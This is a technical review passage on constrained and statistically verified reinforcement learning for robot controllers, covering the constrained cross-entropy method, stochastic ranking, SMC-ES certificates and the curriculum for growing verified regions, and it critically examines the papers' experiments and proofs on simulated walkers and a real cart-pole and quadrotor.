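where G is a controller's expected return, H its expected cost, and q the cost that a fraction ρ of the sampled controllers do not exceed. U equals G for a feasible controller and 0 for any other, and u is the value that the top fraction ρ reach. The expression 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first line therefore covers rounds with too few feasible candidates, and the second line covers the rest. The distribution moves approximately along the gradient of log L with the set of survivors held fixed, so this method, like an evolution strategy, estimates a gradient without backpropagation.

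The proof assumes that returns are positive and bounded away from zero, and that returns, costs and weights are all bounded. The cut-offs q and u must be unique, and the distribution must not collapse or reach the edge of its allowed range. The equation must have exactly one solution from each starting point. The batches must grow from round to round, while the step size shrinks to zero slowly enough that the steps sum to infinity. If the equation's resting points are also isolated from one another, the distribution converges to one of them with probability 1, though that point may be only a local optimum.

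The theorem does not show that the search settles at a point that satisfies the constraint. It could settle where the cost is above the limit but every small change raises it further. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper, summarised the result as convergence to a feasible local maximum, which is more than the theorem states. The theorem also gives no bound on the error after a finite number of rounds.

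Because the constraint is on expected cost, even a feasible controller comes with no guarantee for a single episode.

### A robot with a goal and a forbidden region

Wen and Topcu tested the method on a simulated mobile robot that senses only its immediate surroundings. The map contains a goal and a forbidden region, and each episode lasts 30 steps. The controller is a network with two hidden layers of 30 units. They set up four combinations of objective and constraint and ran each experiment five times. In one combination, the robot had to spend an average of at least 5 steps in the goal. In another, it had to reach the goal without entering the forbidden region, but only in half of the episodes, so a controller that failed in the other half could still count as feasible.

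The baselines were TRPO, which ignores the constraint, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), a version of TRPO that tries to satisfy the constraint at each update. Starting from infeasible controllers, the constrained cross-entropy method found feasible ones in all four experiments. CPO either needed far more episodes to find one or converged to an infeasible controller. CPO had the most trouble when the constraint depended on the whole history of an episode, as "reach the goal and never enter the forbidden region" does. Changing the action in one state barely affects whether such a constraint is met, so policy gradient methods get little information about how to improve.

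Another experiment started from feasible controllers. CPO quickly left the feasible region. The cross-entropy method also left it, so the method does not prevent violations during training, but it returned in much less time than it had taken to become feasible from an infeasible start.

For the constraint on entering the forbidden region, Wen and Topcu also tested TRPO with a fixed penalty weight of 100. The resulting controllers either violated the constraint or were overcautious. The cross-entropy method achieved a higher objective value than any feasible controller from TRPO or CPO. Wen and Topcu tried only one penalty weight, so the comparison doesn't show how well a tuned penalty would have done.

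The NIPS reviewers objected that the experiments covered only one task and questioned whether the method would scale to larger problems. One reviewer asked for a comparison with a simpler alternative, the plain cross-entropy method with a Lagrangian multiplier. The published experiments do not include this comparison, which would separate the effect of the ranking rule from that of the search. SMC-ES later used a related idea, the augmented Lagrangian, with an evolution strategy.

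Wen and Topcu expect their method to need more samples than gradient methods, especially with many weights, because it learns about a controller only by running it. They recommend it for small controllers that carry out short subtasks under a higher-level planner. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, instead search over sequences of actions and use a learned model of the system to predict their outcomes.

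### Stochastic ranking

Ranking every feasible candidate above every infeasible one can trap a search. If the feasible controllers form two separate groups in the space of weights, a search that starts in the worse group has to pass through infeasible controllers to reach the better one, and strict ranking keeps eliminating them. Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, therefore let some infeasible candidates survive if their objective values are good. Their procedure sorts the candidates by repeatedly comparing neighbours. If both are feasible, the one with the better objective moves up. Otherwise, it compares objectives with probability p_f and violations with probability 1 − p_f. Setting p_f to 0 gives strict feasibility-first ranking, and setting it to 1 ignores the constraints.

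The tests covered 13 mathematical functions, with 30 runs each. Strict ranking did worse than p_f = 0.45 on six functions and about as well on the other seven. Raising p_f from 0.45 to 0.475 improved the best solutions on most functions, but on one function the search then found a feasible solution in only 6 of 30 runs. On most functions, the method also beat a penalty that grew on a fixed schedule. These results support allowing a few violations during the search, but a small change in p_f can greatly affect the outcome.

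### Scheduling vehicles in a factory

*Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies stochastic ranking to a neural controller. Driverless vehicles carry material around a simulated factory floor, where new jobs arrive without warning and vehicles break down. The controller chooses a vehicle and a simple rule for picking its next job, such as "earliest due date first". The objective is to finish all the jobs as early as possible while keeping the average delay per job to at most 50, though an individual job can be much later. The controller receives both figures only after the last job.

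ACERL is an evolution strategy that uses 256 noisy copies of the controller per update. It ranks copies against each other only if they trained on the same set of jobs, since results from different sets are not comparable, and it favours job sets on which the controller is doing badly. A separate constraint allows only idle vehicles to receive jobs. RCPOM, one of the gradient baselines, enforces this at every step by removing unavailable vehicles from the list of possible actions. The limit on delay cannot be enforced this way, because it depends on the whole episode.

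ACERL met the delay limit in 100% of tests on the eight training sets and 97% on eight new ones. RCPOM met it in 60% and 63%, and other gradient methods did about as well. The "earliest due date" rule alone reached 86% and 73%, better than any of the gradient methods. However, the new sets were slightly altered copies of the training sets. With larger alterations, ACERL's rate varied between 75% and 95%. When the team left one of the original sets out of training, ACERL's average delay on that set was 54.0, above the limit, compared with 33.9 for the due-date rule.

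Hu and colleagues also changed how the evolution strategy scored its copies, keeping the rest of ACERL the same:

| Scoring of the copies | Limit met, training sets | Limit met, new sets |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic ranking | 100% | 97% |
| Weighted sum of finishing time and delay penalty | 95% | 92% |
| Ranking by finishing time alone | 93% | 93% |

Copies ranked without regard to delay still produced controllers that met the limit 93% of the time. Most of ACERL's lead over the gradient methods must therefore come from something other than how it handles the constraint, probably an evolution strategy's ability to learn from a single score at the end of an episode. Ranking also no longer had an advantage over the weighted sum when every job set received equal training time. The two then met the limit 91% and 92% of the time on the training sets, and both met it 92% of the time on the new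 ones.

### What replaces the penalty weight

Hu and colleagues recommend stochastic ranking partly because it has only one parameter, which they call easy to tune. In their mathematical analysis, they approximate it by the score

p_f · return − (1 − p_f) · penalty

which is a weighted sum. A p_f of 0.45 corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.55 / 0.45, or about 1.22. The real procedure has an advantage over this approximation, because it compares returns only with returns and violations only with violations. Measuring delay in minutes instead of seconds leaves the ranking unchanged, whereas in a sum of return and delay the weight would have to increase 60-fold. A p_f that works on one task is therefore more likely to work on another than a penalty weight is, though Runarsson and Yao's 6 runs out of 30 show that it can still need adjusting.

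Wen and Topcu's rule has neither λ nor p_f, but the surviving fraction ρ plays part of their role by setting how many candidates must be feasible before the rule ranks by return. With ρ = 0.3, it ranks by return even if 70% of the batch violates the constraint. With ρ = 0.6, six of the ten cart-pole controllers would survive. Only five are feasible, so the rule would rank by cost and also keep controller 5, which leaves the track in 8% of its episodes. The designer must also choose the initial spread, the step size, the number of candidates per round and the number of episodes per candidate.

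The scale of the returns also matters, because survivors with higher returns count for more in the refit. Where an objective could be zero or negative, Wen and Topcu replaced it with its exponential. For two survivors with objectives of 1 and 3, this would change their shares in the refit from 25% and 75% to 12% and 88%.

Adding a second constraint may mean the designer again has to choose weights. If some cart-pole controllers leave the track and others overheat the motor, the designer can rank them by violation only after deciding how many centimetres of overshoot are as bad as one degree of excess temperature.

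## SMC-ES: evolution strategies with a statistical safety certificate

Wen and Topcu's ranking rule accepts a controller if its estimated average cost is within a limit. Curcio and colleagues' SMC-ES algorithm applies a stricter test. An evolution strategy trains a controller until it has no violations in any scenario of a training set, and a separate program then runs it on fresh random scenarios. If it fails in any of them, those scenarios join the training set and training resumes. If it never fails, it receives a statistical certificate with ε = δ = 1%.

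SMC-ES combines evolution strategies (ES) with statistical model checking (SMC). Ordinary model checking examines every state a system can reach, which isn't feasible for a robot whose joint angles vary continuously. Statistical model checking runs the system in randomly chosen scenarios and uses the results to put an upper bound on the probability of failure. The tester only needs to run the system, so the method also works on a simulator whose equations are secret or too complicated to analyse. In *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems*, Sen, Viswanathan and Agha developed an early version for deployed systems that a tester can watch but not control. Their algorithm has to reach a verdict from a fixed set of recorded runs, whereas SMC-ES can simulate as many new runs as it needs.

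### The loop

Ideally, an engineer would want the controller with the highest worst-case return among all those that satisfy the constraints in every possible scenario. Curcio and colleagues point out that for general nonlinear systems even the question of whether a safe controller exists is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case. They settle for a controller that is safe in all but a small fraction of scenarios, and find it with a loop adapted from Esposito, Leva and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems With Formal Quality Guarantees*. That earlier work designed a controller for an industrial system modelled by 1,276 equations, in a few hours on an ordinary workstation. SMC-ES uses an evolution strategy as the optimiser so that the loop can handle neural networks with many weights. It works as follows:

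1. Draw random scenarios and use a clustering method to pick a small, representative training set.
2. Train a controller on this set. Among the controllers that have no violations in any of its scenarios, keep the one with the highest worst-case return.
3. Run this controller on fresh random scenarios. A scenario is a counterexample if the controller violates a constraint or if its return falls below a target set slightly under the worst case from step 2.
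4. If there are counterexamples, add them to the training set and go back to step 2. If there are none, output the controller with its certificate.

The certificate therefore covers the return as well as safety. The loop may also run out of computing time and output nothing, which doesn't prove that no safe controller exists.

A counterexample is useful because the same weights fail on it in the same way each time, so the trainer can tell exactly when a change has fixed the problem. For this reason, Curcio and colleagues describe the system in terms of scenarios instead of the random transitions of a Markov decision process.

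However, the checker finds counterexamples only by chance. The loop can remove common failures and then moderately rare ones, but it usually stops once failures are too rare to appear in a single check.

### Training on the worst scenarios

SMC-ES measures violation by adding up how far the system exceeds the limit at each step of an episode. If the cart's position limit is 2.4 and its position is 2.5 at one step and 2.6 at the next, the total is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The total is zero only if the constraint held at every step, so an episode with zero violation satisfies the hard constraint.

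Running every noisy copy on every training scenario would be expensive, and more so as counterexamples accumulate. At the start of each update, SMC-ES therefore runs the current controller on the whole set and selects the "Pareto-worst" scenarios. It leaves out a scenario if another one is at least as bad in both return and violation, and strictly worse in one of them. Suppose the training set has five scenarios:

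| Scenario | Return | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 480 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 0 |
| C | 350 | 0.4 |
| D | 420 | 0.9 |
| E | 460 | 0.3 |

Scenario A drops out because B has a lower return and the same violation. Scenario E drops out because C is worse in both respects. The noisy copies then run only on B, C and D, so 200 copies need 600 episodes instead of 1,000. If the update makes the controller worse in scenario A, the next run on all five scenarios will reveal it.

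In the first round of training, SMC-ES averages each copy's results over the selected scenarios. After a failed check, it uses the lowest return and the largest violation instead, so good results in B and C do not offset leaving the track in D. These later rounds also use a lower learning rate, since they are meant to repair a controller that mostly works.

### The augmented Lagrangian score

The evolution strategy needs a single number for each copy. SMC-ES computes it with an augmented Lagrangian, which subtracts both a linear and a quadratic penalty from the return:

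h = J − Σₚ [ λₚ C̃ₚ + (μₚ / 2) C̃ₚ² ], with C̃ₚ = max(Cₚ, −λₚ / μₚ)

Here J is the copy's return, Cₚ its violation of constraint number p, and λₚ and μₚ are weights that the program adjusts during training. The update then proceeds as in an ordinary evolution strategy, with h in place of the return. (The published pseudocode subtracts the two scores of each pair in the wrong order, which would move the weights towards the worse copies. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, a follow-up paper, give the correct order.)

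The quadratic term penalizes large violations heavily but small ones hardly at all. With μ = 100, it subtracts 200 points from a copy's score for a violation of 2 but only 0.005 points for a violation of 0.01. If cutting a corner by 0.01 adds one point of return, the search will keep cutting the corner. The linear term can prevent this because its slope doesn't vanish near zero. With λ = 20, the total penalty for the small violation is 0.205 points, which is still too little, and λ would have to reach about 100 to outweigh the extra point. A purely quadratic penalty would need an enormous μ to do the same.

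The maximum in the formula matters when a controller can satisfy a constraint with room to spare, making C negative. It ensures that extra room beyond a certain point earns no reward. In SMC-ES, C is never negative, so the maximum has no effect as long as λ isn't negative either. The textbook augmented Lagrangian adds μC to λ after each round, so if C is never negative, λ can never fall, whereas it can in the Lagrangian methods that Spoor and colleagues tested. SMC-ES uses a more elaborate rule that adjusts both weights according to the average results of the noisy copies.

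The score only guides the search. A controller with a tiny violation and a high return could have the best score, but SMC-ES will not keep it, because step 2 accepts only controllers with exactly zero violation in every training scenario. The designer therefore doesn't need to find a penalty weight that balances safety and return correctly, although a badly chosen weight could still prevent the search from finding an acceptable controller.

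### Deriving the certificate

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of all scenarios, and p is greater than ε. The probability that it gets through N independent random scenarios without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. To keep the probability of such a lucky pass at or below δ, it is enough that

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ, or N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

With ε = δ = 0.01 this gives N ≥ 4.605 / 0.01005 = 458.2, so 459 clean episodes are enough. The formula doesn't depend on how the controller was trained or on the number of weights, sensors and joints, so the same 459 episodes would do for a cart or a humanoid.

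| Permitted failure rate ε | Permitted chance of a lucky pass δ | Clean episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 1% | 1% | 459 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 688 |
| 1% | one in a million | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4,603 |
| one in a million | 1% | about 4.6 million |

N grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ but in proportion to 1/ε, so raising the confidence increases N much less than lowering the failure rate does.

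Curcio and colleagues report that their checks required well over 1,000 consecutive clean episodes, more than twice the minimum. This is probably because their checker uses a general procedure for estimating probabilities, which draws samples until a stopping rule is met. The extra episodes support a stronger guarantee than the certificate states. With 1,000 clean episodes and the same 99% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.46% instead of 1%.

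### A 1% risk in use

At a failure rate of 1% per episode, the probability of at least one failure in 100 independent episodes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The certificate allows a risk this high, but the actual risk may be much lower, since the true failure rate may be far below 1%. To limit the risk over all 100 episodes to 1%, an engineer would need an ε of about 0.01% and some 46,000 clean episodes.

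For the humanoid, an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds of simulated time, so 100 episodes amount to at most 25 minutes of walking. Even that total overstates how much continuous walking was tested, because each episode begins from a new starting state. The certificate doesn't cover an episode beyond step 1,000, when the body may be in a posture that never occurs near the start. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) likewise describes the guarantee as covering finite trajectories.

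The SMC-ES paper claims in its introduction that the trained humanoid "never falls regardless of its initial state", which is stronger than the certificate supports. The certificate supports, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of episodes end in a fall or a return below the stated bound. The starting states also come from Gymnasium's default distribution, which places the humanoid in nearly the same upright posture every time, so the certificate doesn't cover a humanoid that starts in a crouch or with a shove in the back. In the experiments without noise, scenarios differ only in this small variation in the starting state.

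### Repeated verification

The calculation of 459 episodes assumes a single check, but SMC-ES checks a new controller after every round of training and stops at the first clean result, so one lucky pass ends the search. If the trainer keeps producing controllers that fail slightly more than 1% of the time, each has nearly a 1% chance of passing a check of 459 episodes. The chance that at least one has passed is nearly 10% after 10 attempts and about 63% after 100. If each check passes an unsafe controller with probability at most δ, the probability that one gets through in K checks can be as high as Kδ. Using fresh scenarios for every check doesn't prevent this, because each check still gives an unsafe controller another chance to pass.

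Curcio and colleagues take a theorem from Esposito and colleagues and state it for one call of the checker on one fixed function. If the call returns no counterexample, the failure probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. Their proof that SMC-ES is correct applies this theorem to the final call without adjusting for the earlier calls, which all use the same δ. Picchiami, one of Esposito's co-authors, also claims in the thesis *Methods and tools for design and verification of Intelligent Systems* that an algorithm alternating between optimisation and checking has confidence 1 − δ. A single-call theorem doesn't establish that confidence for the whole algorithm unless δ is divided among the checks.

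The standard remedy is to divide δ among the checks. If the loop allows at most 10 checks, each can use δ = 0.1%, which takes 688 clean episodes instead of 459. If there is no fixed maximum, check number k can use δ / (k(k + 1)). These amounts add up to no more than δ however long the loop runs, and the tenth check would need 926 clean episodes. Esposito and Picchiami divide δ this way for a different problem in *Formal Certification of Surrogate Models for Cyber-Physical Systems Verification*. They replaced a slow simulator of a water pump with a fast approximation, and used one statistical test for the approximation's accuracy and another for its predictions. With a total error allowance of 2%, they gave the tests 0.49% and 1%.

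The missing correction therefore leaves a gap in the proof, but it probably makes little difference to the reported controllers. A controller that fails more than 1% of the time has less than a 0.0044% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a failure. If every check required that many clean episodes, the total error probability would stay below 1% for up to about 230 checks. If a user reduced each check to the minimum of 459 episodes, the total could exceed 1% at the second check.

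### Verified walkers

Curcio and colleagues tested SMC-ES on the MuJoCo walking tasks in which the body can fall. During training, they removed the survival bonus and made "no fall" a constraint. They added the bonus back to the reported results to make them comparable with those in other papers. The bonus accounts for 5,000 of the humanoid's verified 12,240.

The table shows the return each controller must reach for an episode to count as a success. The noise column gives the bounds for controllers trained and checked with random errors in the sensors and motors. The last column gives the highest average return among ten gradient methods. DACER achieved it on the humanoid and the hopper, and TD7 on the other two.

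| Task | SMC-ES bound | SMC-ES bound with noise | Best gradient average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 10,978 | 11,888 |
| Ant | 6,505 | 5,766 | 10,133 |
| Walker2d | 6,482 | 4,722 | 7,397 |
| Hopper | 3,763 | 3,272 | 4,104 |

SMC-ES ranked first on the humanoid, third on Walker2d and the hopper, and fifth on the ant. The comparison is in one way unfair to SMC-ES, because its figure is a bound that must hold in at least 99% of episodes, while the gradient methods' figures are averages, which are easier to reach. The gradient figures are also flattering because they come from the methods' own papers or competing ones, which typically average peak performance late in training over 5 to 10 seeds. Some figures differ between papers, such as SAC's average on the humanoid, which is 9,335 in one and 6,555 in another.

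The comparison also favors SMC-ES in some ways. SMC-ES used far more computation, and the results table gives one controller per task without showing how much results varied across repeated training runs. Mania and colleagues found that this variation can be large in random search. It matters less for safety here than it would without a certificate, since a bad run would fail the check and waste only computing time, but it affects how much computation an engineer should expect to need for a good controller.

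### Speed limits and noise

A second group of tasks rewards the robot for speed but sets a maximum velocity. Robots that can fall also have to stay upright. Curcio and colleagues compared SMC-ES with published results for eight safe reinforcement learning methods, including versions of PPO and TRPO with Lagrangian penalties. For each task, the table shows the SMC-ES bounds next to the results of the method from this group with the lowest average cost.

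| Task with speed limit | SMC-ES bound | SMC-ES bound with noise | Lowest average cost of the eight methods | Average return of that method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,288 | 6,336 | 0 | 6,621 |
| Ant | 3,016 | 2,988 | 3.63 | 3,157 |
| Walker2d | 3,099 | 3,002 | 3.72 | 3,072 |
| Hopper | 1,574 | 1,644 | 5.37 | 1,716 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,956 | 2,811 | 0 | 3,025 |
| Swimmer | 158 | 94 | 17.31 | 60 |

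All six SMC-ES controllers passed the check with no violations. Only two of the 48 combinations of safe learning method and task had an average cost of zero: the PID Lagrangian version of PPO on the humanoid and the ordinary Lagrangian version on the half-cheetah. Both had average returns above the SMC-ES bound. They might well have earned the same certificate, but nobody ran the check on them.

The other 46 averages are not as bad as they look beside a column of zeros, because 44 of all 48 are below the usual benchmark limit of 25. The methods therefore mostly did what their designers intended. On most tasks, SMC-ES gives up a few per cent of return or nothing to meet its stricter requirement. The comparison doesn't show how the gradient methods would do if they were trained to a limit of zero.

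For the noise tests, the team multiplied each sensor reading by a random factor close to 1, with a standard deviation of 1%. They also added a random error to each motor command, with a standard deviation of 1% of the motor's full range. The noise lowered the bound by 27% on Walker2d and by 10% to 13% on the other ordinary walking tasks. On two of the speed-limit tasks, the bound was slightly higher with noise. Noise is unlikely to have helped, so differences of a few per cent in these tables probably reflect variation between training runs. Training with noise took more updates but fewer checks. Curcio and colleagues suggest that the noise makes the controller robust, so the training set needs fewer counterexamples.

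This noise changes independently at every step, so its effects largely cancel over an episode. A miscalibrated sensor, a worn joint or an unexpectedly heavy load would cause errors in the same direction throughout. The certificate covers such errors only if the designer includes them in the scenarios. The SMC-ES paper has no hardware experiments, though its follow-ups do.

### Public controllers under the same check

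Curcio and colleagues also ran their checker on 25 trained controllers from RL Baselines3 Zoo, a public collection. They checked only whether the robot entered an unsafe state, such as a fall, and set no requirement on the return. Six controllers passed: four for the hopper, one for Walker2d and one for the ant. None of the four humanoid controllers passed.

The checker rejects a controller after any failure, so a failed check doesn't prove that the controller fails in more than 1% of episodes. A controller that falls in 0.1% of episodes, a tenth of ε, would still fail a 1,000-episode check about 63% of the time. The 19 rejections show that each of these controllers can fall, but not how often.

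Two of the three controllers trained with ARS (Mania and colleagues' random search) passed, as did 4 of the 22 trained with gradient methods. These numbers are too small to rank the methods, but they show that a gradient-trained controller can receive the certificate. The checker needs only the controller's behaviour, so an engineer could use a gradient method in step 2 of the loop. Curcio and colleagues did not try this, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the evolution strategy and how much from the counterexamples.

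Cao and colleagues give two reasons for preferring an evolution strategy. First, it scores whole episodes, so it still works when the controller acts so often that consecutive states are almost identical, which they say makes learning harder for gradient methods. Second, it can train on specified scenarios. The second reason is partly convincing, because a policy gradient method takes random actions, so the same scenario can end in a crash on one run and not on the next. But a gradient method could also replay the scenario many times, or start more of its episodes in states where the last controller failed.

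### Computing cost

Training the humanoid took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores. Curcio and colleagues estimate that a single core would have taken about 10,900 hours, or 15 months. The gradient methods they list took 5 to 20 hours on one graphics card.

| Task | SMC-ES, up to 1,000 cores | SMC-ES, one core (estimate) | Gradient methods, one graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16.6 hours | 10,900 hours | 5–20 hours |
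| Ant | 8.7 hours | 5,750 hours | 4–18 hours |
| Walker2d | 8.1 hours | 3,200 hours | 4–18 hours |
| Hopper | 7.5 hours | 2,900 hours | 4–18 hours |

A core-hour is much cheaper than an hour on a graphics card, so the ratio of hours overstates the difference in cost. A comparison with other evolution strategies avoids this problem. SMC-ES used about 45 times as many core-hours to reach a verified 12,240 on the humanoid as Salimans and colleagues needed to reach a score of 6,000.

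Most of this computation probably comes from running every noisy copy on several scenarios and retraining after each failed check, rather than from the checks themselves. A check of 1,000 episodes takes no more work than one update with 100 noisy copies on ten scenarios, and training takes many updates. The speed-limit tasks needed fewer checks than the ordinary ones. Curcio and colleagues attribute this to the limit, which narrows the robot's range of behaviour and so leaves it fewer ways to fail.

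Adding cores brings diminishing returns. On the half-cheetah with a speed limit, training took 4.05 hours on 128 cores, 2.41 on 256, 1.36 on 512 and 1.02 on 1,024. Eight times as many cores made training only about four times as fast, because the program sends complete sets of weights between machines. Sharing random seeds instead, as Salimans and colleagues do, would remove most of that traffic and shorten training, but it would not reduce the number of episodes to simulate. The SMC-ES team leaves this change for future work.

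## Statistically verified controllers on a real cart-pole and quadrotor

The walkers that SMC-ES trained started almost upright in every episode, so their certificates (a failure rate of at most 1%, with 99% confidence) covered only a small range of starting states. They were also tested only in simulation. Two follow-up studies widened the range of starting states and tested controllers on a real cart-pole and a real quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) enlarged the set of starting states each time a controller passed the check. Cao and colleagues used the same procedure to search for networks small enough for cheap microcontrollers. In the hardware tests, the method with the best record in simulation produced a quadrotor controller that crashed.

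### A first region from a linear model

A verified operating region is a set of starting states over which a controller has earned a certificate. The first region must be one in which safe control is possible, because no training can save a cart that starts near the end of the track at full speed. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo derive it from an approximate linear model of the machine,

sₜ₊₁ = A sₜ + B aₜ

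where s is the state, measured from the target, and a is the action. They combine the model with a linear controller a = F s and look for a matrix P such that the quantity V(s) = sᵀPs gets smaller at every step. This is a Lyapunov condition. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, so a state that starts with V ≤ 1 can never leave the set where V ≤ 1. That set is an ellipsoid centred on the target.

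A system with a single state variable shows how the limits determine the region's size. Suppose sₜ₊₁ = 1.1 sₜ + aₜ, s must stay between −0.35 and 0.35, and the motor can't push harder than 0.06 in either direction. The controller a = −0.3 s shrinks the state to 0.8 of its value at each step, but it stays within the motor's limit only if s is between −0.2 and 0.2. The gentler controller a = −0.15 s shrinks the state to 0.95 of its value at each step and works over the whole permitted range. The best region therefore depends on the controller, so the method has to choose F and P together.

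In *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Cao, Mao and colleagues explain how to do this for several variables at once. The Lyapunov condition is hard to solve directly because it contains products of the unknown matrices F and P. They substitute Q = P⁻¹ and R = FQ to turn it into a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which standard software solves reliably. They then pick the largest-volume ellipsoid that fits inside the safety limits.

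The proof applies to the linear model, which leaves out part of the physics. For a simulated cart-pole, Cao, Mao and colleagues ignored friction and used approximations that hold only for small pole angles. The linear controller on its own then failed to guarantee safety. They warn that if the mismatch is large, there may be no controller that keeps the machine inside the ellipsoid. This weakness matters less for the curriculum than for a method that relies on the proof alone, because the curriculum uses the ellipsoid only as a starting point and checks every controller in a nonlinear simulator.

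### Enlarging the region

An ellipsoid has as many axes as there are state variables, which means four for the cart-pole and twelve for the quadrotor. After training and verifying a controller on the first region, the curriculum repeats three steps:

1. Lengthen one axis of the ellipsoid.
2. Retrain the controller on starting states from the larger ellipsoid, using the SMC-ES loop.
3. If the controller passes the check, keep the larger ellipsoid and go on to the next axis. If no controller passes, go back to the last verified one and fix the axis at its last successful length.

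The process ends when every axis is fixed. Larger steps take fewer rounds but may skip enlargements that would have worked. The curriculum involves many more checks than a single run of SMC-ES. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo use δ = 1% without dividing it among the checks, so the problem of repeated verification grows with the number of rounds.

The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the first ellipsoid for the cart-pole and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor. If these ratios compare volume, which the method tries to maximise, the quadrotor's is larger only because its ellipsoid has twelve axes rather than four. An ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the product of its axes, and the fourth root of 6.14 and the twelfth root of 224.04 are both about 1.57, so the average axis grew by about 57% in each case.

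The baseline is the region that the LMI could certify for a linear controller. That controller may well be safe beyond the certified region, but the simulation tables don't include it. The growth also depends on how conservative the first ellipsoid was. In the later study by Cao and colleagues, the average cart-pole region covered 95% to 98% of the distance between the first ellipsoid and the largest one the safety limits allow, so little room was left to grow.

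A larger region makes the certificate weaker for any particular part of it. The check draws starting states uniformly from a twelve-dimensional ellipsoid, so about 72% of them fall in the outermost tenth of its radius. The first quadrotor region, close to a stationary hover, makes up only 0.45% of the final one, so a controller could fail everywhere in it and still have an overall failure rate below 1%. An engineer needs a separate check for the states in which the drone will spend most of its time. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo report clean checks on both regions, but the quadrotor's verified return is higher on the large region (460) than on the small one inside it (448), so the two results probably belong to controllers from different stages.

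They ran the same safety check on four versions of SAC, a gradient-based method, all trained in simulators with varying physical properties such as mass and friction. The table gives the estimated share of episodes with a violation.

| Method | Cart-pole, first region | Cart-pole, final region | Quadrotor, first region | Quadrotor, final region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy with curriculum | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
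| SAC | 13.66% | 20.20% | 8.58% | 18.69% |
| SAC with Lyapunov-based reward | 2.57% | 7.20% | 5.26% | 14.95% |
| SAC with Lagrangian penalty | 2.55% | 7.06% | 47.62% | 54.05% |
| SAC correcting a linear controller | 4.97% | 8.35% | 14.60% | 40.65% |

On the quadrotor, adding a penalty for violations made SAC more than five times as likely to commit one in the first region. This suggests the baseline needed more tuning or longer training.

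### Tests with a fan

The hardware tests compared the LMI's linear controller with two verified networks, one trained with random errors of 5% in its sensor readings and 1% in its motor commands. The cart started 0.10, 0.20 or 0.28 m from its target and ran for 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo repeated the tests with a high-power fan blowing at the cart-pole. The table shows how many steps each controller took to settle.

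| Start | Fan | Linear controller | Network | Network trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | off | 953 | 770 | 58 |
| 0.20 m | off | 1,000 | 699 | 72 |
| 0.28 m | off | 967 | 941 | 85 |
| 0.10 m | on | 922 | 910 | 72 |
| 0.20 m | on | 969 | 948 | 86 |
| 0.28 m | on | 118 | 1,000 | 62 |

The network trained with noise settled in under two seconds every time. The network trained without noise had a much smaller advantage over the linear controller and did worse than it in the last test. All three controllers earned returns above 960 over the 1,000 steps, so the cart-pole results are evidence of better control but don't show that any controller is safer than the others.

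The quadrotor flew between waypoints in a 4 by 4 by 2.5 m indoor cage. Without a fan running, all three controllers, one linear and two neural networks, completed the course, and the linear one was the slowest. With the fan on, the linear controller failed and both networks finished. The noise-trained network flew most smoothly and had the lowest tracking error, while the other network was faster but less accurate. The simulator's disturbances did not include the fan, so the networks' success with it on is evidence of robustness beyond what the certificate covers.

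Curcio, Cao and Caccamo also tested controllers from the first stage of the curriculum, which had passed verification only on the small region. The first-stage controller trained without noise failed to stabilise the cart-pole. The one trained with noise succeeded, though less steadily than its final version. Neither first-stage quadrotor controller completed the course in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator that the drone's manufacturer had configured to resemble the real machine. The researchers conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer to hardware and that its size can indicate whether a controller is ready. But the final controllers had also trained for longer, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the larger region from the effect of the extra training.

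### Smaller networks, larger regions

Cao and colleagues tried networks with two hidden layers of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 units each. The smallest cart-pole network has 19 weights and the largest quadrotor network has 1,604. They trained each size at control rates of 50 and 100 actions per second (Hz) and in two designs. In the first, the network alone chose the action. In the second, called a residual design, the network corrected a fixed linear controller by adding its output to the controller's. The gradient baselines were SAC with a Lagrangian penalty in the same two designs. The table shows how many of the five sizes passed verification.

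| Task and control rate | SAC | SAC + linear controller | Evolution strategy | Evolution strategy + linear controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, 50 Hz | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Cart-pole, 100 Hz | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Quadrotor, 50 Hz | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Quadrotor, 100 Hz | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The check for the gradient baselines was easier because it covered only the first region and had no requirement on the return. On the quadrotor, the evolution strategy without a linear controller failed with 2 units per layer at both rates and with 4 units at 50 Hz.

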